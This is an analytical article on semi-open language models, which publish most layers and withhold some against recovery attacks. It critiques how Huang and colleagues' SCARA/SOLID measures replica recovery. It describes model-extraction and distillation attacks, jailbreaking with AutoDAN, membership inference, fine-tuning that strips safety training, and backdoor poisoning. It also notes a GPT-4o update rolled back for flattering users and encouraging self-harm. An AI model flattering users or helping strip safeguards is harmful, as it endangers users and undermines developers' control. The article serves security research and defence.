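# Semi-open language models: releasing most layers for fine-tuning while keeping some closed against recovery attacks

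## Partly open language models and where the idea came from

A semi-open language model is a language model whose developer publishes most layers and withholds the rest. Anyone who downloads it can run and retrain the published layers on their own machines. They can also send data through the withheld layers and get results back, but they can't see the parameters inside. *Archilles' Heel in Semi-open LLMs* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2024) presents this arrangement as a remedy for a drawback of closed models, which perform well but leave users little room to adapt them. A known weakness is that an outsider may manage to reconstruct the withheld layers by studying what they do, and would then hold a complete copy of the model.

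### A language model as a stack of layers

A decoder language model, the type behind most current chatbots, predicts the next piece of a text from the pieces before it. Software first splits the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each token in a table. For example, each vector in Llama2-7B, a model that Meta published in 2023, has 4,096 numbers.

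The vectors then pass through a series of layers that all have the same design, known as the transformer. Each layer computes a correction for every token, using that token and the ones before it, and adds the correction to the token's vector. The result is the token's hidden state at that depth. After the last layer, a final step converts the last token's hidden state into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. The software picks a token, appends it to the text and repeats the process.

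Huang and colleagues write the stack as a chain of functions:

f(X) = φ_L( φ_{L−1}( … φ_2( φ_1(X) ) … ) )

Here X is the table of token vectors, with one row per token, φ_i is the i-th layer, and L is the number of layers, which is 32 in Llama2-7B. The bottom layers are nearest the input text, starting with φ_1, and the top layers are nearest the output, ending with φ_L.

Weights are the numbers in a model's layers that are learned during training. Llama2-7B has about seven billion of them, roughly 200 million in each layer. The design of the layers is usually public or easy to guess, so anyone with all the weights has the whole model. Fine-tuning continues training on a smaller, more specialised set of examples, which adjusts the weights slightly for the new task. It requires access to the weights, or help from someone who has that access.

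### One prompt through a model with its first layer closed

Suppose Meta had closed the first layer of Llama2-7B and released the other 31. Meta actually released all of them, but researchers hide a layer of an open model to test the idea. Huang and colleagues arrive at the same split for this model using their selection method, which closes a single layer, about 3% of the weights.

A hospital downloads the 31 open layers, along with the token table and the final step, which are also public in this example. A doctor types "The patient's potassium is". The hospital's computer splits the phrase into tokens, looks up their vectors and sends them to the closed layer. That layer runs either on the developer's server or in a secure enclave, a protected part of a processor designed to hide its contents even from the machine's owner. The closed layer changes the vectors and returns the same number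 of them. The hospital's computer then runs them through layers 2 to 32 and the final step to get probabilities for the next token, with "high", "low" and "normal" presumably among the most likely.

Each additional token requires another pass through the closed layer, so a reply of 300 tokens takes about 300 exchanges. Each exchange adds delay if it crosses a network. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) treats this overhead as a fundamental limitation of any design that splits a model between a user's device and a server.

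To fine-tune the model, the hospital runs its own discharge letters through it, compares the predicted words with the actual ones and adjusts the weights of layers 2 to 32, leaving layer 1 unchanged. Closing layer 1 is convenient because the error signal that guides the adjustment travels from the output downwards and can stop at layer 2. If the developer had closed the top layer instead, the signal would have to pass through that layer before it reached anything the hospital could train.

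The hospital can also record every vector that enters or leaves the closed layer, because it needs those vectors to run the model. In a recovery attack, someone uses these records, or just the model's final answers, to train a substitute for layer 1 until the whole model works like the original.

### Between an API and open weights

Semi-open release is one of several ways to offer a language model. Most commercial developers offer theirs through an API, which lets a customer's software send requests to the developer's servers. The main options differ in what the developer gives the user and where the user's data ends up.

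| Form of release | What the user gets | What the user can train | Where the user's data goes |
|---|---|---|---|
| API only | Text replies | Nothing | To the developer |
| Fine-tuning API | Replies from an adapted copy that the developer hosts | The developer's model, by the developer's procedure | To the developer, training examples included |
| Embedding API | A vector for each text | A separate model that takes the vectors as input | To the developer |
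| Semi-open | Weights of most layers, use of the rest | The open layers | Depends on where the closed layers run |
| Open weights | All weights | Everything | Nowhere, if the user runs the model locally |

Fine-tuning APIs partly meet users' wishes. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) note that OpenAI allowed fine-tuning of GPT-3.5 by January 2024, but they describe such services as more restrictive and more costly than working with the weights, and limited to what the developer has chosen to implement. *LoRA-Leak* (2025), a study of privacy attacks on fine-tuned models, reports that developers do not publish the training algorithms behind these services, that users cannot freely set the training parameters, and that OpenAI's API does not return the loss on a given input, the basic measure of how badly the model predicted it.

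An embedding API returns a vector that represents the meaning of a text, which a customer can use to build a search engine or a classifier. Similarly, the closed first layer of the semi-open model in the hospital example is in effect an embedding service that returns one vector per token, but the customer also has the rest of the model, which takes those vectors as input.

Kapoor and colleagues define an open model as one with widely available weights, whether or not the developer also releases code or training data. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) names BLOOM, Pythia and OLMo as models whose developers have gone further and published every element of the training process. A semi-open model does not meet even Kapoor and colleagues' definition, because the downloaded files cannot work alone if one layer is missing.

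Split inference also divides a model in two, but usually gives the user much less of it. In the version that *What Does the Server See?* (2026) examines, the user's device holds a small first segment and the server holds the large remainder, so that the user can avoid sending it raw text. Our hospital does the reverse, running nearly all of the model on its own machines and only the first step elsewhere. The comparison matters for privacy because the study finds that a server can often reconstruct a user's text from the hidden states it receives, more easily at some layers than at others.

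### What developers fear and what users want

Training a large model is expensive, and anyone with a copy of the weights has the result. Zanella-Béguelin, Tople and colleagues (2021), in *Grey-box Extraction of Natural Language Models*, list three reasons for keeping weights behind an API: intellectual property; security, since access to the weights makes it easier to craft inputs that fool the model; and the privacy of people in the training data, which may leave traces in the weights. Intellectual property probably matters most in commercial practice, since *What Does the Server See?* attributes vendors' reluctance to release complete models to the competitive advantage the models give them.

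Releasing weights is also irreversible. A developer can close an API user's account, but Kapoor and colleagues point out that nobody can revoke weights that people have already downloaded, and that users can share them through file-sharing networks against the developer's wishes. They cite Meta's first LLaMA model, in March 2023, to show how hard it is to enforce limits on who may have the weights. The open layers of a semi-open model cannot be revoked either, so the developer is betting that they are of little use without the closed ones.

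Users also have a reason to avoid fine-tuning APIs, because they must upload their training data to another company. A hospital that wants a model to write in the style of its discharge letters, for example, would have to upload patients' records. Kapoor and colleagues name healthcare and finance as fields where running a model locally matters, because the content is sensitive or regulation governs how organisations store and transfer it. Such organisations often want on-premises deployment, where the model runs inside their own infrastructure and neither data nor queries leave it. Huang and colleagues observe that this moves the risk to the vendor, because its model now runs on hardware that someone else controls and may attack.

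A semi-open release gives each side part of what it wants, but how much the user gains depends on where the closed layer runs. If layer 1 runs on the developer's server, every prompt still leaves the hospital as token vectors, which anyone with the public token table can turn back into words. Only an enclave on the hospital's premises would hide both the weights from the hospital and the records from the developer.

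### From grey-box extraction to SOLID

The idea of hiding only part of a network is older than the term "semi-open". In 2020 Mo and colleagues proposed DarkneTZ, a system for small networks on personal devices. Later work uses it as the standard example of putting only the last layers into protected hardware. A year after DarkneTZ, early research into what an outsider can learn about the hidden part of a network when the rest is public produced rather discouraging results.

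Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues studied text classifiers made of two parts: a public encoder, such as Google's BERT, which turns a text into a vector, and a private final layer, which turns the vector into a score for each class. They called the attacker "grey-box" because the attacker knows part of the model. A "white-box" attacker knows all of it, and a "black-box" attacker sees only its answers. The private layer computes a linear function, f(x) = Ax + b, where x is the vector and the matrix A and list of constants b are hidden. The attacker can compute x with the public encoder and get the scores from the API. With enough of these pairs, the attacker can work out A and b, much as two points determine a straight line.

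In theory, the attack needs one more query than the vector has numbers. In the experiments, it needed at most twice as many queries as the vector has numbers, or 1,536 for the standard version of BERT, whose vectors have 768 numbers. The copies then agreed with the original on every test input. The attack also worked when the API returned probabilities instead of raw scores, because the recovered layer differs from the original only in ways that leave the probabilities unchanged. Ordinary inputs for the task worked well as queries, so the queries did not have to look suspicious.

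All this assumed that the developer left the public encoder unchanged. When the developer also fine-tuned the encoder, the attacker's vectors were only approximations and the copies got worse. On a test of whether a sentence is positive or negative, the copy's agreement with the original was 10% below that of the best earlier attack, though the algebraic method used 1,821 queries instead of 67,349. It did poorly on a harder task with three classes.

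The result does not transfer directly to the hospital's model. For a two-class task, the private layer in these experiments had about 1,500 parameters, while one layer of Llama2-7B has about 200 million. A transformer layer is also not linear, so its weights can't be found by solving a simple system of equations. Attacks on semi-open models train a substitute instead. In both settings, though, the attacker has the public part and can observe how the private part behaves.

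By 2023 others had brought partial release to large language models. Shen and colleagues' Split-and-Privatize framework, as Huang and colleagues describe it, leaves the bottom six layers with the user and keeps the deeper ones with the vendor. Huang and colleagues still call their own work, to the best of their knowledge, the first to explore a semi-open deployment framework for large language models. This claim is hard to reconcile with Split-and-Privatize unless "semi-open" means closing only a few layers.

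Huang, Li and colleagues (2024) began their line of work with *Enhancing the Resilience of LLMs Against Grey-Box Extractions*, a paper at an AI safety workshop at the machine-learning conference ICML 2024. They introduced EX-Priv, a simple procedure for choosing a few early layers to keep private. They reported that hiding one layer of Llama2-7B protected it about as well as hiding all 32. They also offered a proof that an infinitely deep transformer has a transition layer, a depth before which closing a layer is said to defeat recovery. Both claims appear in all the group's later publications.

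The longer paper appeared as a preprint on 15 October 2024, with a method named SCARA replacing EX-Priv. SCARA closes a few bottom layers and estimates how many need to be closed without running any attack. The preprint covered five models, six fine-tuning tasks and sixteen benchmarks for judging the attackers' copies. It claimed that SCARA protected models about as well as rival schemes while closing less than a tenth as many weights.

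The authors revised the preprint in January and October 2025, and their case for the method changed. The 2024 abstract focuses on letting users customise more of the model and doesn't mention special hardware. *On-Premises LLM Deployment Demands a Middle Path*, a position-paper version in the 2025 programme of ICLR, another machine-learning conference, argues that vendors should place closed models inside users' own infrastructure to protect data privacy and limit misuse. The final version, *A Middle Path for On-Premises LLM Deployment* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2025), appeared in November 2025 in the proceedings of EMNLP, a conference on language processing. It calls the method SOLID, places the closed layers in a secure environment on the user's premises and refers to "distillation attacks" where the first version had "recovery attacks".

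SCARA, the position paper and SOLID are thus three versions of one paper, so their agreement does not count as replication. The workshop paper adds little independent evidence because largely the same people wrote it.

The models are also old. The main experiments used Llama2-70B, Llama2-7B, Mistral-7B, Phi-2 and Phi-1.5, all from 2023. Huang and colleagues added a sixth, OPT-350M, from 2022, to see how well their estimate works on a small model. These experiments cannot show whether one closed layer protects a 2026 model equally well. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* still describes the vulnerability of private layers as poorly understood, and says it may depend on architecture, model size and the attacker's method, among other things.

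Preprint searches up to October 2026 found no commercial product and no 2026 release that ships most of a language model's layers and withholds the others. These searches would miss a product that no researcher has written about, so one may exist. The nearest recent proposal, *Toward Open Weight Models Without Risks* (El Feghali and Patel, 2026), would instead release every weight and withhold a key that unlocks the model's restricted abilities.

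## What closing layers can protect, and what it cannot

A developer might close part of a model to keep its weights secret, to stop others from making a working copy, to prevent misuse, or to protect people's data. These aims involve different adversaries, and protection against one may do nothing to stop another.

| Aim | Adversary | Protection has failed when |
|---|---|---|
| Secret weights | Anyone who wants the numbers in the closed layers | The adversary knows those numbers, or some of them |
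| No working copy | A competitor or customer who wants the model without paying for it | A replica does the same tasks about as well, whatever its weights |
| No misuse | A user with harmful purposes, who may be a paying customer | The model helps with something the developer forbids |
| Private data: users | Whoever runs the closed layers | Someone outside the user's organisation can read its prompts, replies or fine-tuning examples |
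| Private data: training set | Anyone who can query the model | An outsider learns what the training set contained about a person |

Huang and colleagues built SCARA to prevent a working copy. In the earlier workshop paper, Huang and colleagues had already defined the threat as attacks that replicate a model's functionality. SCARA looks for the smallest set of closed layers that satisfies

R(I) ≤ (1 + ε) R([L])

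Here I is the set of closed layers, [L] is the set of all layers, and ε is a small tolerance. R is the recovery ratio, the replica's benchmark score divided by the victim's. The condition is that an attacker who has the open layers should end up with a replica barely better than one made from a model whose layers were all closed. It depends only on benchmark scores, so the measured ratio would not change if the exact weights of layer 1 leaked or if someone extracted a patient's record from the model.

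The closed layers in the 2025 version guard the vendor's model against theft. They don't add privacy for users, although Huang and colleagues begin with users who need to keep private data on their own premises. That privacy comes from running everything on site, and a fully open model on the same machines would be just as private.

### Losing weights without losing the model, and the reverse

A developer can lose some secret weights and still have a model that nobody else can run. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024) describes an attack that extracted the final matrix of commercial models through their APIs. A language model multiplies a hidden state by this matrix to get a score for every token in the vocabulary. There are more scores than numbers in the hidden state (32,000 against 4,096 in Llama2-7B), so the scores cannot vary independently, and an attacker can recover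 the matrix from the pattern in them. OpenAI gave permission beforehand and helped confirm that the method worked on its models. The matrix is a small part of a model and cannot generate text by itself.

A recovery attack can copy a semi-open model's behavior without recovering its closed weights. Huang and colleagues point out that the attacker does not need to reproduce the closed layer exactly, because the attacker can retrain the open layers together with a substitute until the whole model works. Layer 1 of the replica may then have quite different weights from the developer's layer 1. The developer's weights remain secret but lose much of their commercial value. This could also complicate a lawsuit, because finding layers 2 to 32 in a suspect model proves little when anyone may download them, and the substitute for layer 1 need not contain any of the developer's weights.

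For a company that sells access to a model, a working copy is clearly the greater loss, so SCARA's target makes commercial sense.

### Attacks on privacy and safety training

Huang and colleagues did run one test that bears on data and misuse, using Llama2-7B. They chose three attacks that need only the model's answers:

- A membership inference attack tries to tell whether a given text was in the training data. The score is the chance, in percent, that the attack ranks a text from the training data above one from elsewhere, so 50 amounts to guessing. The test used news articles.
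- An attribute inference attack tries to work out personal details, such as someone's age or home town. The score is the percentage of cases in which the right answer is among the top three guesses. The test used a set of Reddit comments.
- A prompt injection attack manipulates the input to make the model produce something it should not. The score is the percentage of attempts that succeed, judged by keywords in the response.

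They compared SCARA with SAP-DP, their own extension of Split-and-Privatize, which closes every layer above the sixth and adds random noise to the model's output scores. They also gave each attack a reference value, which they call the gold standard. Lower numbers are better for the defender.

| Attack | SCARA | SAP-DP | Reference value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Membership inference | 72.3 | 72.2 | 58.0 |
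| Attribute inference | 85.0 | 83.9 | 43.9 |
| Prompt injection | 26.5 | 24.9 | 0.0 |

SCARA is far from the reference value in every row, and Huang and colleagues list this among the method's limitations. It is hard to judge how serious the gaps are because the appendix explains the reference value only for prompt injection, where it comes from LED, a separate defence that reduced the success rate to zero. The unexplained values, 58.0 and 43.9, may be results for other defences, but without knowing which ones, a reader can't tell whether a developer could realistically reach them.

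The comparison also lacks the most useful baseline, the original Llama2-7B with no layers closed. A semi-open model computes the same function as the original, so an attacker who sees only the answers should do equally well against both. Huang and colleagues essentially say this when they note that SCARA does not perturb the model's output. Closing more layers would not help either. SAP-DP closes 26 of the 32 layers and adds noise, yet its scores are only 0.1 to 1.6 points lower than SCARA's.

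Two of the attacks have misleading names. The attribute inference test, which Staab and colleagues devised in 2023, has models guess personal details about people from their Reddit comments. A high score shows that a model is good at profiling people from text it is given, which is a kind of misuse, but Huang and colleagues describe attribute inference as an attack on the training data. The prompt injection test used AutoDAN, a program that generates prompts to get around a model's safety training. Most researchers would call this jailbreaking and reserve "prompt injection" for instructions hidden in a document or web page that the model reads. Only the membership result is clearly about data the model has learned from.

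That result matters to a hospital that fine-tunes the model on discharge letters. The letters may leave traces in the weights, and someone who can query the fine-tuned model might be able to tell whether a particular patient's letter was in the training data. Closing layer 1 cannot hide these traces, because fine-tuning changes only layers 2 to 32. The figure of 72.3 may also understate the risk from insiders. Someone with a copy of the fine-tuned layers can study weights and hidden states as well as answers, and Huang and colleagues did not test such attacks.

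### Misuse and the power to withdraw service

Users of a semi-open model can fine-tune most of its layers, which can weaken its safety training. The closed layers still give the developer some control over whether the model runs at all.

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* describes how developers of fully closed models can check who their customers are, watch for misuse, enforce their rules, and correct or withdraw a model that turns out to be dangerous. In April 2025, for example, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then returned to an earlier version after outside evaluators found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI could not have done this with its open-weight model, gpt-oss-120b, because users already had their own copies.

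A developer that runs layer 1 of a semi-open model on its own server can read almost the entire conversation, because prompts and replies both pass through that layer token by token. It can also keep logs, refuse particular requests and close accounts.

If layer 1 runs in a secure enclave on the hospital's premises, the developer sees nothing unless the enclave sends reports back. The developer can withdraw service only if the enclave is designed to stop working without regular renewal and nobody breaks into the hardware.

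In both arrangements, the developer can stop a user by withdrawing service only while that user needs the real layer 1. A user who has trained an adequate substitute can carry on without permission. Preventing misuse this way therefore requires preventing such substitutes, which may take stronger protection than SCARA's condition provides. A replica with a low average score across sixteen benchmarks is a poor commercial product but could still be good enough for one narrow harmful task.

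Withdrawing access also achieves little if the user can switch to another model. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* cites estimates that the best open-weight models trail the frontier by only 6 to 12 months. Withdrawing access from someone who misuses a semi-open model matters most when that model can do something that freely available models cannot.

The same power is a risk for honest users. One benefit of published weights, according to Zingg, Tramèr and colleagues (2026) in *Can Open Be Too Open?*, is that nobody can later take the model away from users who have the hardware to run it. The hospital does not have this assurance, because its fine-tuned layers stop working if the developer goes bankrupt or retires layer 1. Replacing layer 1 with an improved version could also cause problems, because the hospital adapted its layers to the old one.

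Other researchers have tried to make the open weights themselves harder to misuse. Tamper-resistant training prepares a model to withstand harmful fine-tuning. But according to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, published in March 2026, enough fine-tuning can undo any model's safeguards, so such methods can only make the safeguards take more work to remove.

One recent design does use a small protected component against misuse. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Immunity*, who are a different group from the authors of SCARA, add a component after the model's final layer. It takes each token's hidden state h, written as a row of numbers, and returns

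O(h) = (h W hᵀ) h

W is a matrix that the developer fixes in advance. The expression in brackets is a single number, so the component only rescales h. An adapter after it undoes the rescaling, which leaves the model's answers almost unchanged.

During fine-tuning, the error signal has to travel back through the component to reach the open layers. Every term of that signal contains hW or hWᵀ as a factor, where h is a hidden state. The developer chooses W so that both products are close to zero for the hidden states that harmful examples produce. The signal from those examples then vanishes before it reaches the layers below, so they learn nothing from the examples. An exact zero would wipe out h itself, so in practice the component uses a threshold and blocks the signal when hW is close enough to zero.

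Across six combinations of model and dataset, the method kept the success rate of harmful requests after fine-tuning close to its level before release. On BeaverTails, one of the datasets, it was less effective at blocking harmful examples without also blocking safe ones. The attacker in these experiments had limited resources, such as one graphics processor with 80 GB of memory and about a hundred harmful examples.

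*Gradient Immunity* excludes attackers who delete, bypass, replace or retrain the protected component. This is a large exclusion because a recovery attack replaces a protected component. It is especially important here because the component and its adapter together hardly change the model's answers, so the model would work without them. The defence therefore needs another way to keep them in place, such as encryption, but the experiments did not test any. SCARA deals with an attacker who replaces the closed part, but it does not address misuse, which *Gradient Immunity* targets.

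### What auditors and researchers lose

Outsiders also study models to find faults or to understand how they work. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues, 2026) examines which kinds of research are possible with closed and open-weight models. Under its definition, a model is open-weight only if the developer provides all the weights, the tokenizer (the software that splits text into tokens), a full account of the architecture and enough code to run the model on any input. A semi-open model does not meet this definition, but it gives researchers much more than a closed one does.

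Researchers can use any model to show that a certain behaviour is possible, but measuring a model's performance or comparing it with another model requires more. Michaelov and colleagues identify three problems with using closed models for such measurements and comparisons, and a semi-open release affects each problem differently.

The versioning problem is that a provider can change or retire a model, so nobody can repeat earlier experiments on it. In one cited test of recognising prime numbers, the scores of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 shifted by as much as 60% within three months of 2023. Researchers can keep copies of the open layers, but the provider could still change layer 1, which is closed. Researchers could save layer 1's outputs for a fixed set of inputs and compare them later, which would reveal most changes but would not let them restore the old layer.

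A chat product may include hidden instructions, filters, web search and other software, so researchers cannot tell what the language model itself contributes (the credit assignment problem). A semi-open release largely solves this, because users assemble the system themselves and control everything outside the closed layer.

The information restriction problem is that a closed model returns only text. A doctor using the model for diagnosis, for example, would want to know how confident it is, and most ways of estimating this need the probabilities the model gives to its possible answers. In the hospital example, the final step runs locally, so the hospital has these probabilities. A design that closed the final layers could withhold them.

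Hidden early layers hinder mechanistic interpretability most, the study of how a model's internal parts produce its behaviour. Michaelov and colleagues consider closed models useless for this research and open-weight models sometimes sufficient. With layer 1 closed, researchers can see the layer's inputs and outputs and examine every layer above it. They cannot see how layer 1 combines information from different tokens or test the effect of changing its weights, so they can trace a behaviour down through the model only as far as layer 2.

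Auditors would also lose a common way of finding dangerous inputs, which is to trace the error signal from the model's output back to its input to see which changes to the text would have the most effect. The signal cannot pass through layer 1 unless the developer offers that as a service. This would also hinder attackers, so some of what auditors lose is a gain in security. Zingg and colleagues note that attackers can use knowledge of a model's weights to improve their attacks.

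An audit may also need to establish that users are running the model the auditor examined. Anyone with the complete weights can check this by computing a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if the file does. The hospital can do this for layers 2 to 32 but has to take layer 1 on trust. The developer, or an intruder on its server, could alter layer 1 for a single customer without changing any of the hashes the hospital can compute. Comparing saved outputs might not reveal a change that affects only a few rare inputs.

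Zingg and colleagues argue that even with complete weights, outsiders currently cannot confirm that the weights came from the published training data, because repeating the training does not give identical results and few organisations could afford to do it. They add that a few poisoned documents are often enough to plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour triggered by a particular input. Closing layer 1 therefore removes some of the checks available to outsiders, but those checks were already incomplete.

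### Legal status

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires providers of general-purpose AI models to prepare technical documentation for the authorities and information for companies that build on the model. They must also have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of the training content. Article 53(2) exempts models released under a free and open-source licence from the two documentation duties. The licence must allow people to access, use, modify and distribute the model, and the provider must publish the parameters, including the weights, and information on the architecture and how to use the model. The exemption does not cover models that pose systemic risk.

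A semi-open model almost certainly fails these conditions. The article does not provide for publishing only some of the weights, and users cannot modify or distribute a layer they never receive. Under the European Commission's guidelines of July 2025, the provider also must not charge for the model, so a developer that sold access to layer 1 would fail that condition too. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the article's wording is hard to read any other way.

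The Act defines a general-purpose model partly by its ability to perform a wide range of tasks competently. If the closed layer works as intended, the open layers cannot perform those tasks without it, which weakens any claim by the developer that they are a model in their own right.

Some small models may be exempt from these duties anyway. The guidelines use 10²³ training operations as a rough threshold for a general-purpose model. Meta trained Llama2-7B on two trillion tokens, which took about 8 × 10²² operations by the usual estimate of six per parameter per token, just below the threshold. Llama2-70B took about ten times as much. The developer of a larger semi-open model can expect the same documentation duties as the developer of an API-only model.

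A semi-open model also fails to meet the Open Source AI Definition, which the Open Source Initiative published in October 2024, because some of its parameters are not released. The definition requires the freedom to use, study, modify and share a system, and calls for release of its parameters, the code for training and running it, and detailed information about its training data. Many ordinary open-weight models fail too, usually because their developers disclose too little about the data.

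## Testing how much an attacker can recover

To test whether closed layers keep an attacker from making a working copy of a model, researchers try to make one themselves. They treat some layers of a public model as closed, build a replica from the rest and compare it with the original. Huang and colleagues judged every design in their papers this way, so their conclusions depend on how strong their attacks were and how they scored the results.

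### The three attack settings

The attacker in these experiments knows the model's architecture, including the design of the closed layers, and has the weights of the open layers. The attacker queries the model, records the responses, puts a substitute with random weights in place of each closed layer, and trains. Huang and colleagues used three settings:

- In FT-all, the attacker trains the whole model on the victim's answers. The open layers can then adapt to a substitute that behaves differently from the original layer.
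- In FT-closed, the attacker trains only the substitutes and keeps the open layers exactly as the developer released them.
- In SEM, the attacker trains the substitute on the hidden states that come out of the closed part. Training reduces the average squared difference between the substitute's vectors and the real ones.

SEM gives the attacker the most information. If layer 1 of Llama2-7B is closed, a 512-token document produces 512 vectors of 4,096 numbers each, or about two million numbers to imitate. FT-all and FT-closed train only on the text of the answers. SEM is also realistic for a model with closed bottom layers, because the hospital can record the vectors those layers output.

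The standard attack used 51,000 samples. Half came from Alpaca, a collection of instructions and responses, and half from practice questions that accompany MMLU, a benchmark of exam questions in 57 subjects. In FT-all and FT-closed, the attacker went through the samples five times, or three times for Llama2-70B. Huang and colleagues repeated the attacks on the smaller models with three sets of random starting values, but used only one for Llama2-70B. In SEM, the attacker trained substitutes for SOLID's closed layers by going through their data 30 times.

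### What the recovery ratio measures

Huang and colleagues then gave each replica sixteen benchmarks, covering commonsense reasoning, reading comprehension, factual knowledge, code, mathematics and general ability. They summarised the results with the recovery ratio, which the 2025 version calls the distillation ratio:

R(I) = E[ s( f(X; θ_FT(I, D)), Y ) ] / E[ s( f(X; θ), Y ) ]

X is a test question, Y is the correct answer and s is the score for the model's response. θ is the victim's weights, and θ_FT(I, D) is the replica's weights after an attack on the closed layers I with the attack data D. E is an average over test questions in the denominator, and over test questions, attack datasets and random starting values in the numerator.

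The design goal from the previous section, R(I) ≤ (1 + ε) R([L]), limits this ratio to 1 + ε times the ratio for a model whose layers are all closed. For Llama2-7B, the fully closed ratio averaged 25.9% over the benchmarks, so with ε = 0.05 a design passes if its average is at most 27.2%. SOLID's design, with one closed layer, averaged 25.3% under FT-all.

The 25.3% figure overstates how much of the model's ability was recovered, because many of the benchmarks are multiple-choice. The scoring software picks the option to which the model assigns the highest probability, so even a broken model is sometimes right. PIQA, for example, tests everyday physical knowledge with two options per question, so guessing scores 50%. The original Llama2-70B scored 80.7%, and the replica built with two bottom layers closed scored 50.5%, which gives a recovery ratio of 63% even though the replica learned essentially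 nothing.

A chance-corrected ratio removes this effect:

(replica − chance) / (victim − chance)

The share of the victim's above-chance score that a replica recovers is 0% if the replica guesses and 100% if it matches the victim. For PIQA, it is (50.5 − 50) / (80.7 − 50), or about 2%. The same calculation can be done for other benchmarks with the scores in the appendix, and the table shows a selection for the Llama2-70B replica under FT-all.

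| Benchmark | Chance | Victim | Replica | Recovery ratio | Chance-corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIQA | 50 | 80.7 | 50.5 | 63% | 2% |
| WinoGrande | 50 | 74.7 | 51.2 | 69% | 5% |
| BoolQ | 50 | 86.7 | 37.9 | 44% | −33% |
| ARC-easy | 25 | 80.4 | 25.6 | 32% | 1% |
| MMLU | 25 | 63.1 | 23.2 | 37% | −5% |
| TriviaQA | 0 | 73.5 | 0.0 | 0% | 0% |
| GSM8K | 0 | 53.2 | 0.0 | 0% | 0% |

The figure for BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, is negative probably because the replica answered "no" almost every time, which is correct for about 38% of the questions. TriviaQA and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, require the model to write out an answer, so guessing scores nothing.

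The same arithmetic gives the average recovery ratio of a model that only guesses. Such a model scores 50% on the three benchmarks with two options, 25% on the five with four options and zero on the rest. The first column below shows these scores divided by each victim's scores and averaged using Huang and colleagues' method.

| Victim | Pure guessing | SOLID | Fully closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-70B | 23.0% | 21.9% | 22.8% |
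| Llama2-7B | 25.7% | 25.3% | 25.9% |
| Mistral-7B | 23.3% | 22.5% | 22.8% |
| Phi-2 | 23.2% | 23.9% | 22.4% |

An average in the low or middle twenties is therefore the floor. The floor is higher for Llama2-7B than for Llama2-70B because the smaller model's own scores are lower, so the same score from guessing is a larger share of them. This can make comparisons of ratios across models misleading.

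Some of the appendix tables calculate the average differently, dividing the replica's mean score by the victim's mean score. This gives 30.8% for the Llama2-7B replica instead of about 25%, but guessing gives 31.4% by the same method, so the replica still does no better than guessing.

Phi-2 is a partial exception. On ARC-easy, a set of school science questions, its replica scored 34.6% with two layers closed and 27.0% with the whole model closed. The chance-corrected ratio is 17%, so the open layers helped the attacker a little. The difference is small on average, with SOLID only 1.5 points above the fully closed model.

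The other two settings gave similar results. On Llama2-70B, SOLID's average recovery was 22.6% under FT-closed and 22.4% under SEM. The same three settings recovered 77% to 78% of Llama2-70B when only its last layer was closed, which shows that the attacks can work.

A high recovery ratio does not establish that the replica behaves like the victim. Two models can each answer 60% of questions correctly and still disagree on many of them. *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (Zhao, Li et al., 2025) uses "fidelity" for how closely a copy matches its target. The ratio can exceed 100%, as it did on MMLU for Llama2-7B with only the last layer closed. The replica had trained on MMLU practice questions, so some of its score may reflect ordinary learning rather than copying. This distinction may not matter much to a vendor worried about competition, because customers care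 about how well the replica works.

### How far the attacker's budget went

An attack that fails with 51,000 samples might succeed with more. Huang and colleagues tested this on Llama2-7B by enlarging the attack dataset almost tenfold.

| Samples | SOLID (first layer closed) | Only last layer closed |
|---|---|---|
| 51,000 | 25.3% | 86.5% |
| 100,000 | 25.3% | 89.1% |
| 200,000 | 25.2% | 91.3% |
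| 300,000 | 25.5% | 94.5% |
| 500,000 | 25.8% | 96.9% |

More data clearly helped the attacker when the last layer was closed, but with the first layer closed, the average score rose by only half a point and stayed at the floor. A separate appendix table gives slightly different figures for SOLID, from 24.9% to 25.5%, but the trend is just as flat. Only MMLU rose steadily, from 24.3% to 26.4%. This may not reflect real learning, because a model that always picks the same letter can score slightly above 25% if the right answers are unevenly spread across the letters. The larger datasets also added conversations, mathematics and answers from OpenAI's models, so the mix of material changed along with the quantity.

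This is good evidence against a cheap attack with a few hundred thousand ordinary queries. It is much weaker evidence against a determined competitor, because the largest attack was still small. Each sample had at most 512 tokens, so the total was at most

500,000 × 512 × 5 = 1.28 billion token passes

where a token pass means training once on one token. This is less than 0.1% of Llama 2's two trillion training tokens. At six operations per parameter per token, the attack took about 5 × 10¹⁹ operations, which a single A100, a data-centre processor from 2020, could perform in roughly five days. A company that would otherwise have to train its own model could afford a thousand times as much.

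An attacker does not need to repeat all of Meta's training, since 31 of the 32 layers are already trained. But the substitute layer has about 200 million weights and processed only about six tokens per weight during training, compared with roughly 300 for the original model. These experiments don't show whether recovery would begin at ten times the attacker's training budget, at a hundred times, or only when it matched the developer's.

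Benchmark scores are also a poor way to detect early progress. A replica may improve steadily at predicting text while its multiple-choice scores remain at chance. The average loss on ordinary text would show this progress, as would the remaining difference between the substitute's hidden states and the real ones.

That second measurement would be especially useful for SEM, where the attacker has complete inputs and outputs for a single layer and trains a substitute of the same design. The average recovery ratio for Llama2-7B was still only 25.0%, again at the floor. Small errors in layer 1 may ruin the output of the layers above it, as Huang and colleagues argue, or the training may have been so poorly tuned that the substitute never came close to imitating the layer. Benchmark scores alone cannot distinguish between these explanations, which have opposite implications for a developer.

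Llama2-70B had the weakest test of any model. The simulated attacker trained on 51,000 samples three times, which is at most 78 million tokens counting repeats, or 0.004% of the number used to train Llama 2. The data-scaling experiment did not include Llama2-70B.

### A realistic copier would not start from nothing

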